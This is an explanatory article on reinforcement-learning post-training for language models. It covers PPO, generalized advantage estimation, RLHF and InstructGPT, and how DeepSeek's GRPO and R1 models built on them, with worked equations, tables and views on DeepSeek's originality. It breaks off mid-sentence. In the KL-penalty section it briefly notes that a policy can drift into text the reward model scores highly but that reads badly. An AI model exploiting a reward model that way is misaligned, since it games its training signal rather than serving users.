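# DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning post-training and what it owes to published PPO and RLHF research

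## PPO and RLHF before DeepSeek

A large language model starts out as a *base model*, a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Base models continue text and are poor at answering questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a Meta base model given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a law on internet gambling. Developers turn a base model into an assistant or a solver of mathematics problems through *post-training*, which covers all training after the base model is finished. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, some procedure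 scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Between February 2024 and January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models and two reasoning models trained with it, R1-Zero and R1. The algorithm modified one that OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had published in 2017. Much of the rest of the training procedure also had precedents in papers by OpenAI and others on training models from human judgments. People disagree about how much DeepSeek owes to that work.

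### A language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives rewards. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick actions. For a language model, the situation at any moment (the state, $s_t$) is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The model itself is the policy, because it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to every possible next token, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

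Lambert points out that reinforcement learning is a slightly forced fit for language models. A robot's action changes the situation it faces next, whereas a language model in training usually gets a prompt from a dataset and writes one answer, which doesn't affect the next prompt. The policy also starts as a capable pretrained model rather than a randomly initialized one, so bad training can damage abilities it already has. And the reward normally arrives once, for the whole answer, so it doesn't show which of several hundred tokens contributed to it.

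Policy gradient methods handle this with a simple rule: make each sampled token more or less likely, in proportion to how well things turned out. The direction in which to move the weights is an average over the $N$ tokens in a batch of samples:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \hat A_t \times \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The gradient term is the change in weights that would make token $a_t$ more likely, and the multiplier $\hat A_t$ sets the size and direction of the update. The raw reward could serve as the multiplier, but the updates would be noisy. Suppose a model gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the rewards are 10 and 9. Both rewards are positive, so whichever answer the model samples becomes more likely. A single sample pushes the log-odds of the better answer by either $+5$ or $-4.5$. The average push, $+0.25$, is correct, but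 it is so small compared with this variation that it takes many samples to estimate reliably.

Now subtract the expected reward, 9.5, before multiplying. The better answer has a multiplier of $+0.5$, the worse one $-0.5$, and each sample gives a push of exactly $+0.25$. The number subtracted is the *baseline*. It leaves the average push unchanged as long as it depends only on what came before the action. What remains after the subtraction is an estimate of the *advantage*, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, define as

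$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the expected reward from state $s_t$ onwards under the policy, and $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the expected reward after choosing action $a_t$ in that state. A positive advantage means the action was better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Using the advantage as the multiplier gives nearly the lowest noise possible, but its true value is unknown, so training uses an estimate.

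### The value model and the parameter lambda

The estimate usually comes from a second neural network, the *value model* or critic, which learns to predict the reward still to come from a partly written answer. Each new token changes this forecast. If $r_t$ is any reward received at step $t$, the surprise that the token brings is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Language-model training normally sets it to 1, which removes the discount. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed in 2015 at the University of California, Berkeley, adds up the surprises from the current token to the end, with weights that shrink at a rate set by a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

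$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

For example, suppose an answer has three tokens and ends with a reward of 1. If the value model forecasts 0.5 before the first token, 0.6 after it and 0.3 after the second, the surprises are 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7. The advantages depend on $\lambda$ as follows.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
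| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the estimate for the second token is negative, because the forecast fell when the model wrote it, but at $\lambda = 1$ it is positive, because the final reward of 1 is higher than the earlier forecast of 0.6. Which estimate is better depends on how much one trusts the value model. With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate has little noise, but any error in the forecasts biases the training, and more data does not remove that bias. With $\lambda = 1$ the value model serves only as a baseline, so its errors cause no bias, but the estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the answer. Values in between accept some bias in exchange for less noise.

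Schulman and colleagues credit the GAE formula to papers from 1998 and 2009. They present the analysis, and the use of the formula with a wider set of algorithms, as their own contribution.

### PPO's clipped objective

An advantage estimate gives the direction of an update but not a safe size for it. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to make several updates from each batch of data, but doing this with the plain policy gradient often ruins the policy. An earlier method, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), put a hard limit on the distance between the old policy and the new one, measured by *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. TRPO was reliable but complicated. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) sought the same reliability with ordinary gradient steps.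 John Schulman, who was also lead author on the GAE paper, was at OpenAI by then.

Their algorithm, PPO, compares $p_\text{new}$, the probability of a sampled token under the current weights, with $p_\text{old}$, its probability under the weights that produced the sample:

$$\rho_t = \frac{p_\text{new}}{p_\text{old}}$$

The ratio starts at 1 and moves as training proceeds. PPO then maximises the following quantity, in which $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ stands for the average over the sampled tokens:

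$$L^{CLIP}(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer endpoint. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, the paper's suggested value, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the old policy sampled it, and its advantage is $+1$. As training raises the probability to 0.12, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the objective rises with it. If the probability reaches 0.15, the ratio is 1.5, but the clipped term stays at 1.2. The objective uses the smaller of the two, so raising the probability above 0.12 doesn't increase it further. The table shows the other three cases.

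| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | no further push up |
| +1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | push back up |
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | no further push down |
| −1 | 0.15 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | push back down |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the policy has already moved that token's probability far in the favoured direction. If the probability has moved the wrong way, the full gradient still applies. Clipping does not strictly limit the ratio of new to old probability, because all tokens share the same weights and updates driven by other tokens can still push a ratio past 1.2.

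Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks with three random seeds each, on a scale where a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The main alternative, a penalty on the KL divergence from the old policy, reached 0.74 at best. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, though it was below zero because of a single task, the "half cheetah". On 49 Atari games, PPO learned faster than its rivals in 30, but ACER, an older and more complicated algorithm, had the best score at the end of training in 28 games, against 19 for PPO. The case for PPO therefore rested as much on simplicity as on scores. The robot policies were small networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the paper did not cover language.

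### From video clips to InstructGPT

PPO needs a reward, but no formula provides one for most of what people want from a language model. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) gets the reward from human preferences. The idea predates the field's use of deep learning, and Lambert traces it to TAMER, a system in which people scored an agent's actions one by one. Modern work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind.

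Its authors showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A neural network, the *reward model*, learnt to predict the choices. It gave each clip a score $R$, and the difference between two scores set the predicted odds:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers the first clip, and a one-point lead for that clip raises the chance to about 73%. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like chess ratings. Christiano and colleagues then trained the policy on the predicted reward while collecting new comparisons. On the robotics tasks they used 700 human comparisons per task, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach behaviours such as a backflip, for which nobody had a good reward formula. They trained their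 policies with two policy gradient methods, TRPO and A2C, rather than PPO, which OpenAI published a month later.

Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the approach to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. About 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model to continue text in a cheerful or descriptive style. Summarisation took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The models copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the result, perhaps because they were using simple rules of thumb.

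Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied a stricter procedure to the same task. Working closely with their labellers, they collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used PPO to train the summariser. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. Length explains part of this difference, since the feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for these models by about five points, but people still preferred a 6.7-billion-parameter version to the references about 65% of the time.

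The reward in that paper had a second term, which became standard:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the first part is the reward model's score. The second is the *KL penalty*, which penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model, here the supervised fine-tuned model. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. It keeps the policy from collapsing into one kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's output similar to the text the reward model was trained on. A reward model only approximates human opinion, and a policy that strays far enough will produce text that scores well but reads badly. The KL penalty applies to the policy's total drift from the reference model, whereas PPO's clipping limits each step only relative to a recent version of the policy, so many small steps can still add up to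 a large change.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask. They hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of the time, in three steps to produce InstructGPT.

| Step | What happened | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learnt to imitate them | 12,725 |
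| 2. Reward model | Contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a model learnt to predict the rankings | 33,207 |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | The model from step 1 answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO updated the policy | 31,144 |

The second step involved more human judgment than the prompt counts suggest. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the reward model was trained on roughly ten times as many pairs as prompts. The third step needed no human labels. Its prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, and the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors.

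In the PPO stage, Ouyang and colleagues clipped at 0.2, used no discount, and applied a KL penalty to each token with $\beta = 0.02$. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference copy gives it 0.1, the penalty for that token is $0.02 \times \log 5$, or about 0.03. One such penalty is negligible, but a hundred of them reduce the reward by 3.2 points. When the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference does, the penalty becomes a small bonus, though on average over the policy's own samples it cannot be negative. The full reward is therefore a small penalty or bonus at every token and one large score at the end.

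In the main result, contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The value of reinforcement learning is clearer from the comparison with the step 1 model, which was trained on the human demonstrations but not on rewards. The full InstructGPT won that comparison about 73% of the time. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

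InstructGPT's performance fell on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and the team recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the PPO updates. The preferences used in training came from a small group following OpenAI's instructions, whose members agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

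When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in late 2022, it said it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with small differences in data collection. Lambert treats InstructGPT's three steps as the canonical recipe of the period, and their purpose was to make answers more helpful. Nearly half of InstructGPT's customer prompts asked for free-form text such as stories, which no program can check for correctness, and the listed uses did not include mathematical reasoning.

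### Four networks in memory

PPO-based RLHF is awkward to run because it keeps four networks going at once. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, lists them:

- the policy, which is the model in training;
- the reward model, which scores finished answers;
- the value model, which forecasts the reward from unfinished ones;
- the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting policy, which the KL penalty needs.

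PPO's "old policy" does not require a fifth, since the trainer can store the old probabilities when it samples the answers.

The four networks need different amounts of memory. The reward model and the reference model are frozen and only have to run. The policy and the value model are also trained, so the trainer must hold their gradients and the optimiser's running averages as well as their weights. In a common arrangement, a trained network takes about 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2. If each network has 7 billion parameters, the policy and the value model would take about 112 gigabytes each and the two frozen networks 14 each, not counting memory for the text being processed. The value model alone would take about 44% of that total.

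That sum assumes a value model as large as the policy. Stiennon and colleagues used one of that size. They gave it separate weights because sharing weights with the policy risked damaging the policy early in training. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a value model of 6 billion parameters each, even for their 175-billion-parameter policy. Larger reward models had been unstable in training and would have required much more compute, and in early trials the small ones produced equally good policies. On the same rough count, their value model took up only about 3% of the memory, so the amount of memory a critic needed was partly a matter of choice.

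In *DeepSeekMath*, DeepSeek's researchers (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) made two objections to PPO. The first is that the value model is typically comparable in size to the policy, which adds a substantial memory and computation burden. The second is that the value model is hard to train to be accurate at every token when the reward model scores only the last one. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), drops the value model and uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same question as the baseline.

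### DeepSeek and its releases

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. It publishes the weights of its main models, so others can download and run them, along with papers on how it trained them. In the DeepSeekMath paper, Shao and colleagues cite the 2017 PPO paper for the clipped objective, cite the GAE paper for the advantage, credit InstructGPT for the per-token KL penalty, and call GRPO a variant of PPO. It is therefore agreed that DeepSeek built on published work, but people dispute how much it added in later releases.

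- **February 2024:** DeepSeek publishes the DeepSeekMath paper, which introduces GRPO.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI releases a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.
- **December 2024:** DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V3, whose base model became the starting point for R1-Zero and R1.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1-Zero and R1, with a preprint describing their training.
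- **September 2025:** *Nature* publishes the R1 paper after peer review.

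## Three views of what DeepSeek owed and what it added

DeepSeek trained its two reasoning models differently, which matters for judging what it owed to earlier research. It trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the DeepSeek-V3 base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. R1-Zero solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained R1, which got most of the public attention, through a longer procedure that alternated supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

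Some observers regard R1 as a skilful application of known techniques. Others credit DeepSeek with a real contribution that the rest of the field then learnt from. A third group thinks DeepSeek owed most to the output of OpenAI's models and less to OpenAI's papers. These views overlap, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has voiced two of them.

### R1 as an application of known techniques

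Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, an American competitor of DeepSeek, argued in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 deserved the attention R1 had received. He called V3 "the real innovation" and singled out two efficiency improvements. One was to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results that a model reuses as it writes, and the other was to "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. He considered R1 "much less interesting from an innovation or engineering perspective" because it "essentially replicates what OpenAI has done with o1".

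His argument depends on timing. He says Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and many other companies had found that they could greatly improve a model's mathematics and programming by training its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer, with reinforcement learning. They were all still spending little on this stage, and raising the budget from $100,000 to $1 million was enough to produce huge gains. At such a time, several companies can build a good reasoning model if they start from a strong pretrained one. On this view, R1 is mostly evidence of how good V3 was.

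Figures DeepSeek published later fit this account. The version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) revised after peer review puts the computing cost of R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This is about a twentieth of the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3. The sum leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model, but Amodei's guess that R1 was "probably very cheap" to produce from V3 looks right. His statement that R1 and o1 had similar results also looks right. On AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, o1 led by 75.7% to 71.5%.

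The word "replicates" is harder to defend. OpenAI had not published the details of o1's training, so DeepSeek could aim for the same result but could not copy the method. Amodei was comparing R1 with what leading laboratories already knew in private, which outsiders cannot check. He also never mentioned R1-Zero, the model on which DeepSeek bases its own claim to novelty. A reader in the online discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* found this strange, and asked whether R1-Zero had been "already obvious to the big labs" or whether Amodei was deliberately playing it down. The reader quoted the team behind ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, who considered R1-Zero significantly more important than R1. The commentary *DeepSeek Don't Panic*, which came from outside the large laboratories, mostly accepts Amodei's view that V3 was the bigger technical innovation.

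Hassabis was blunter in Paris on 9 February 2025: "Despite the hype, there's no actual new scientific advance," he said, according to NBC Miami's *DeepSeek's AI model is ‘the best work' out of China*. He said DeepSeek was using known techniques, but praised its "extremely good engineering" and called the model probably the best work he had seen from China. The next day he told Bloomberg Television he saw no "new silver bullet technologies", as Sun and Mackenzie (2025) reported in *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*.

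Hassabis did not list the known techniques. By 2022, other researchers had published four that DeepSeek used somewhere in R1: the clipped objective, the KL penalty, reward models learnt from preferences, and supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. This does not settle whether a new use of existing techniques counts as an advance. Linux Foundation Europe's *Open Source AI* takes the middle position that DeepSeek made no massive algorithmic breakthroughs but applied existing techniques "in novel ways".

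### A contribution that others learnt from

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote in a post of 24 January that DeepSeek had "profited from open research and open source" and that its researchers "came up with new ideas and built them on top of other people's work" (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). He added that everyone could now profit from the result because DeepSeek had published it.

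LeCun cited two examples of what DeepSeek had used. These were PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, and Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Both came from Meta, his employer at the time, so he had a stake in the matter. Neither is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and he didn't say what DeepSeek's new ideas were.

Other researchers were more specific about influence. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Elizabeth Gibney's September 2025 news report for *Nature*, quotes Huan Sun of Ohio State University, who called R1 "quite influential" and said that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the model-sharing company Hugging Face who refereed the paper, said R1 had "kick-started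 a revolution". He described researchers applying its methods to existing models and trying to extend them beyond mathematics and code. Neither gave a count, and Sun hedged her claim with "might". The report also says R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, but downloads don't measure how many people adopted DeepSeek's training methods.

DeepSeek's own claim is narrower. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges earlier work that rewarded sound intermediate steps, as well as methods such as STaR, which repeatedly fine-tuned a model on its own chains of thought that had led to correct answers. The one difference it claims is that DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding final results, with no supervised fine-tuning first. DeepSeek skipped that step because a model that starts by imitating human-written solutions may explore less, since those solutions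 often leave out the checking and second thoughts that went into them.

DeepSeek's best claim to originality may therefore be that it removed parts of the standard procedure. R1-Zero did without InstructGPT's human demonstrations and learnt reward model, and GRPO had already dropped the value model. Each time, DeepSeek bet that an expensive component was unnecessary for problems with checkable answers. None of the omissions needed deep new mathematics, which helps to explain why Hassabis saw no scientific advance in work that Tunstall considered a revolution.

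### A debt to models rather than papers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2025 Sun and Mackenzie reported that OpenAI and Microsoft were investigating whether a group tied to DeepSeek had obtained data from OpenAI to use for distillation. In the interview in which he dismissed silver bullets, Hassabis said DeepSeek seemed "to have relied on some Western models to distill from", but gave no specifics.

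If that is right, a history of algorithms leaves out most of what DeepSeek owed. A developer that trains a model on answers from another company's model gets some of the benefit of that company's data, labelling and computing, without having to cite any of it. DeepSeek denies that R1 learnt by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers those models had generated. Amodei took no position and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the sake of argument. Outsiders have limited ability to check, because DeepSeek has not published the training data. The commentary *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls R1's technical contributions "tremendous" but faults the paper for saying so little about where the data came from.

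### Where the views part

These positions differ on five points. One is how GRPO relates to PPO, though people largely agree about the facts. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio, its clipping rule and the pull towards a reference model, but changes how it estimates the advantage. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same change and calls the result "a major milestone". People still disagree about how much replacing one component is worth, which is a matter of judgment, and about who had used similar baselines before.

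A program computes *rule-based rewards* by matching an answer or running tests on code. Their origin is more purely a question of dates. In its list of contributions, DeepSeek says that Junxiao Song, who proposed GRPO, also "introduced rule-based rewards for math tasks". This shows who introduced them at DeepSeek, but not whether anyone elsewhere had done so earlier.

It is harder to say whether R1-Zero's reasoning came from its training. Reinforcement learning clearly helped, since the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during it. But Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee of the paper, told Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, that the method needs a model that can already guess decently. If a model makes 15 attempts at a problem and all of them fail, it gets no reward and learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek's researchers partly agree.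 They write that V3's base model had already seen a great deal of reasoning text, which let it produce plausible candidate solutions for reinforcement learning to pick out and improve. The dispute is over how much of the final ability came from this selection and how much was new.

The claim that DeepSeek *needed* the outputs of American models is stronger than the claim that its data included some of them. People often argue for the weaker claim as though it proved the stronger one.

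Amodei and Huan Sun seem to disagree about whether DeepSeek influenced Western work in turn, but they may be describing different groups. If several companies had already found the method privately, its publication could have changed little for them but a great deal for universities, start-ups and everyone else who had been waiting for a recipe.

### What the evidence can show

A citation shows that researchers knew of earlier work and chose to acknowledge it, but not how much their results depended on it. Besides the PPO paper, DeepSeek's researchers cite InstructGPT for the two-stage framework of fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and a 2020 piece by John Schulman, PPO's lead author, for the formula that GRPO uses to estimate KL divergence. The same DeepSeek paper names AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing systems, as the inspiration for a search method that DeepSeek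 tried and listed among its unsuccessful attempts, so the final models owe nothing to them. A laboratory can also learn from a rival's product demonstration, or from the news that something works, and have no paper to cite.

The clipped objective, a formula that PPO and GRPO share, is better evidence that GRPO descends from PPO. Two groups might independently think of subtracting an average reward, which is an old and fairly natural idea, but they would be unlikely to both arrive at PPO's particular combination of a minimum and a clip. DeepSeek doesn't suggest that it did so independently, and it still calls the device "PPO clipping" in its list of contributions.

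A formula's origin doesn't show how important it is in a new method, though, because its function can change. InstructGPT's KL penalty used a fixed reference model. R1-Zero's training also had a KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from its starting point without being penalized for the whole distance.

In an *ablation*, researchers change one component of a system, keep the rest the same, and train again to measure the effect. DeepSeek ran one to compare PPO with GRPO on MATH, a collection of competition problems, using a model with 16 billion parameters. With the parameter $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions of PPO, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO. With $\lambda$ at 1, PPO nearly matched GRPO. The narrow gap makes sense because at that setting PPO's value model serves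 only as a baseline, as the group average does in GRPO. The result suggests that GRPO's advantage lay mainly in saving memory and tuning effort, at least on one type of task and with a model far smaller than R1. It doesn't show how much GRPO owes to earlier research, since the scores would be the same whoever had invented the two algorithms.

None of this evidence shows that the earlier work was *necessary*, because it doesn't show what would have happened without that work. It is easier to show that an ingredient was unnecessary, since one good reasoning model trained without it is enough. Tunstall reasoned this way about OpenAI's outputs. He could not be certain that R1's training had excluded them, but other laboratories' replication attempts suggested to him that the recipe was probably good enough without them. That inference is limited because the people replicating R1 already knew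 that the recipe worked, which DeepSeek's researchers had to find out.

The same test applies to PPO. The citations and the formula show that DeepSeek built on PPO, but it was not the only option, since Christiano and colleagues had managed without it.

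## GRPO compared with PPO

GRPO keeps the core of PPO's formula and changes how it computes the advantage and where it applies the KL penalty. In the DeepSeekMath paper, Shao and colleagues start from PPO's objective for a single answer $o$ that contains $|o|$ tokens:

$$J_{PPO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\min\left(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

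As before, $\rho_t$ is a token's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage $\hat A_t$ comes from generalized advantage estimation, which needs a value model. The KL penalty doesn't appear in the formula because PPO-based RLHF subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the penalty is already included in the advantage.

Under GRPO, the old policy writes a group of $G$ answers to each question instead of one. Each answer $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

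$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The group's average reward does the job of the value model's forecast, and every token in an answer gets the same advantage. The full objective is

$$J_{GRPO}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1 + \dots + J_G}{G}\right], \qquad J_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\left(C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\right)$$

Here $C_{i,t}$ is PPO's clipped term (the minimum in the formula above) for token $t$ of answer $i$, with $\hat A_i$ as the advantage. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the KL divergence from the reference model at that token.

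| | PPO as used in RLHF | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio and clipping | For each token | Same |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes |
| Baseline | Value model's forecast at each token | Average reward of the group |
| Advantage | Differs from token to token | Same for the whole answer |
| Scaling of the advantage | Not part of the formula | Divided by the group's standard deviation |
| KL penalty | Subtracted from the reward | Subtracted from the objective |

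By the earlier rough estimate for four 7-billion-parameter networks, removing the value model cuts the memory for weights and optimiser from about 252 gigabytes to 140. But each batch covers fewer questions. R1-Zero's batches of 512 answers contained 16 answers to each of 32 questions, whereas PPO could have covered 512 different questions with the same number of answers.

### A group of four answers

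Suppose the model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the population standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2}{4}} = 0.433$$

The advantage is $0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73$ for the correct answer and $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$ for each wrong answer. Training then makes every token of the correct answer more likely, including any false start the model later corrected, and every token of the wrong answers less likely, including the sound steps. PPO's value model could in principle distinguish these tokens, but GRPO relies on the differences averaging out over many groups.

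| Correct answers out of four | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | – |

When all four answers have the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers usually add a tiny constant to the denominator. Apart from the KL penalty, the model learns nothing from such a question. With PPO, a single wrong answer would still affect training. If the value model had predicted 0.05, the advantage at $\lambda = 1$ would be −0.05.

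Larger groups make the problem less common. If the model solves a question 5% of the time, a group of four answers contains no correct one 81% of the time. This falls to 44% for a group of 16 and about 4% for a group of 64, the size Shao and colleagues used.

### The KL penalty

Shao and colleagues moved the KL penalty out of the reward so that it wouldn't complicate the advantage calculation. If it had stayed there, two correct answers would have had different rewards whenever one had drifted further from the reference model. For the estimate itself they used a formula from John Schulman's 2020 blog post. If $q$ is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's,

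$$D = q - \log q - 1$$

The usual estimate is $-\log q$. Schulman's adds $q - 1$, which doesn't change the expected value because $q$ averages 1 over tokens that the policy samples, since the reference model's probabilities sum to 1. The added term makes every single estimate zero or positive. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.1, the usual estimate is 1.61 and Schulman's is 0.81. If the probabilities are swapped, the usual estimate is −1.61, a bonus for that token, while Schulman's is 2.39.

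*DeepSeek-R1* adds a second reason for the move. PPO's version sums the penalty over the whole answer, so it may discourage long answers. If the penalty averages 0.001 per token, a 200-token answer loses 0.2 and a 10,000-token answer loses 10, while a correct answer earns only 1. GRPO as published in *DeepSeekMath* averages the penalty over the tokens, so length alone doesn't raise it.

Schulman's formula estimates the KL divergence correctly, but training uses the formula's gradient, and that is a different matter. When the policy hasn't changed since it wrote the answers, Shao and colleagues' derivation gives each token's gradient this multiplier:

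$$\hat A_i + \beta\,(q - 1)$$

For a true KL penalty, the second term would be $\beta \log q$. GRPO's term is close to this when $q$ is near 1, but the difference grows as $q$ moves away from 1. If a token is 100 times more likely under the reference model than under the policy, GRPO pushes its probability up with a strength of $99\beta$ instead of the correct $4.6\beta$. If the token is 100 times less likely under the reference model, GRPO pushes its probability down with a strength of only $0.99\beta$ instead of $4.6\beta$.

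DeepSeek's report on a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), corrects this by multiplying the estimate by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when sampled. The ratio starts at 1, so it doesn't change the estimate's value at first, but it does change the gradient because the ratio has a gradient of its own. The multiplier then becomes $\beta\rho\log q$, as it should. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) proposes another fix, half the square of $\log q$, which also has the right gradient. For the diffusion models in that paper, which don't write text strictly from left to right, it was the most robust of three estimators on Sudoku puzzles.

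### Earlier uses of a group baseline

The idea of using other samples as a baseline is older than GRPO and comes from work on REINFORCE, a policy gradient method that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE can treat a whole answer as one action and multiply the gradient of its log-probability by the reward minus a baseline. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), by Wouter Kool, Herke van Hoof and Max Welling, describes a version that takes several samples and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. *An online sequence-to-sequence model for noisy speech recognition* (2017) had already used a leave-one-out baseline, which it credited to earlier work.

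The leave-one-out advantage of answer $i$ is

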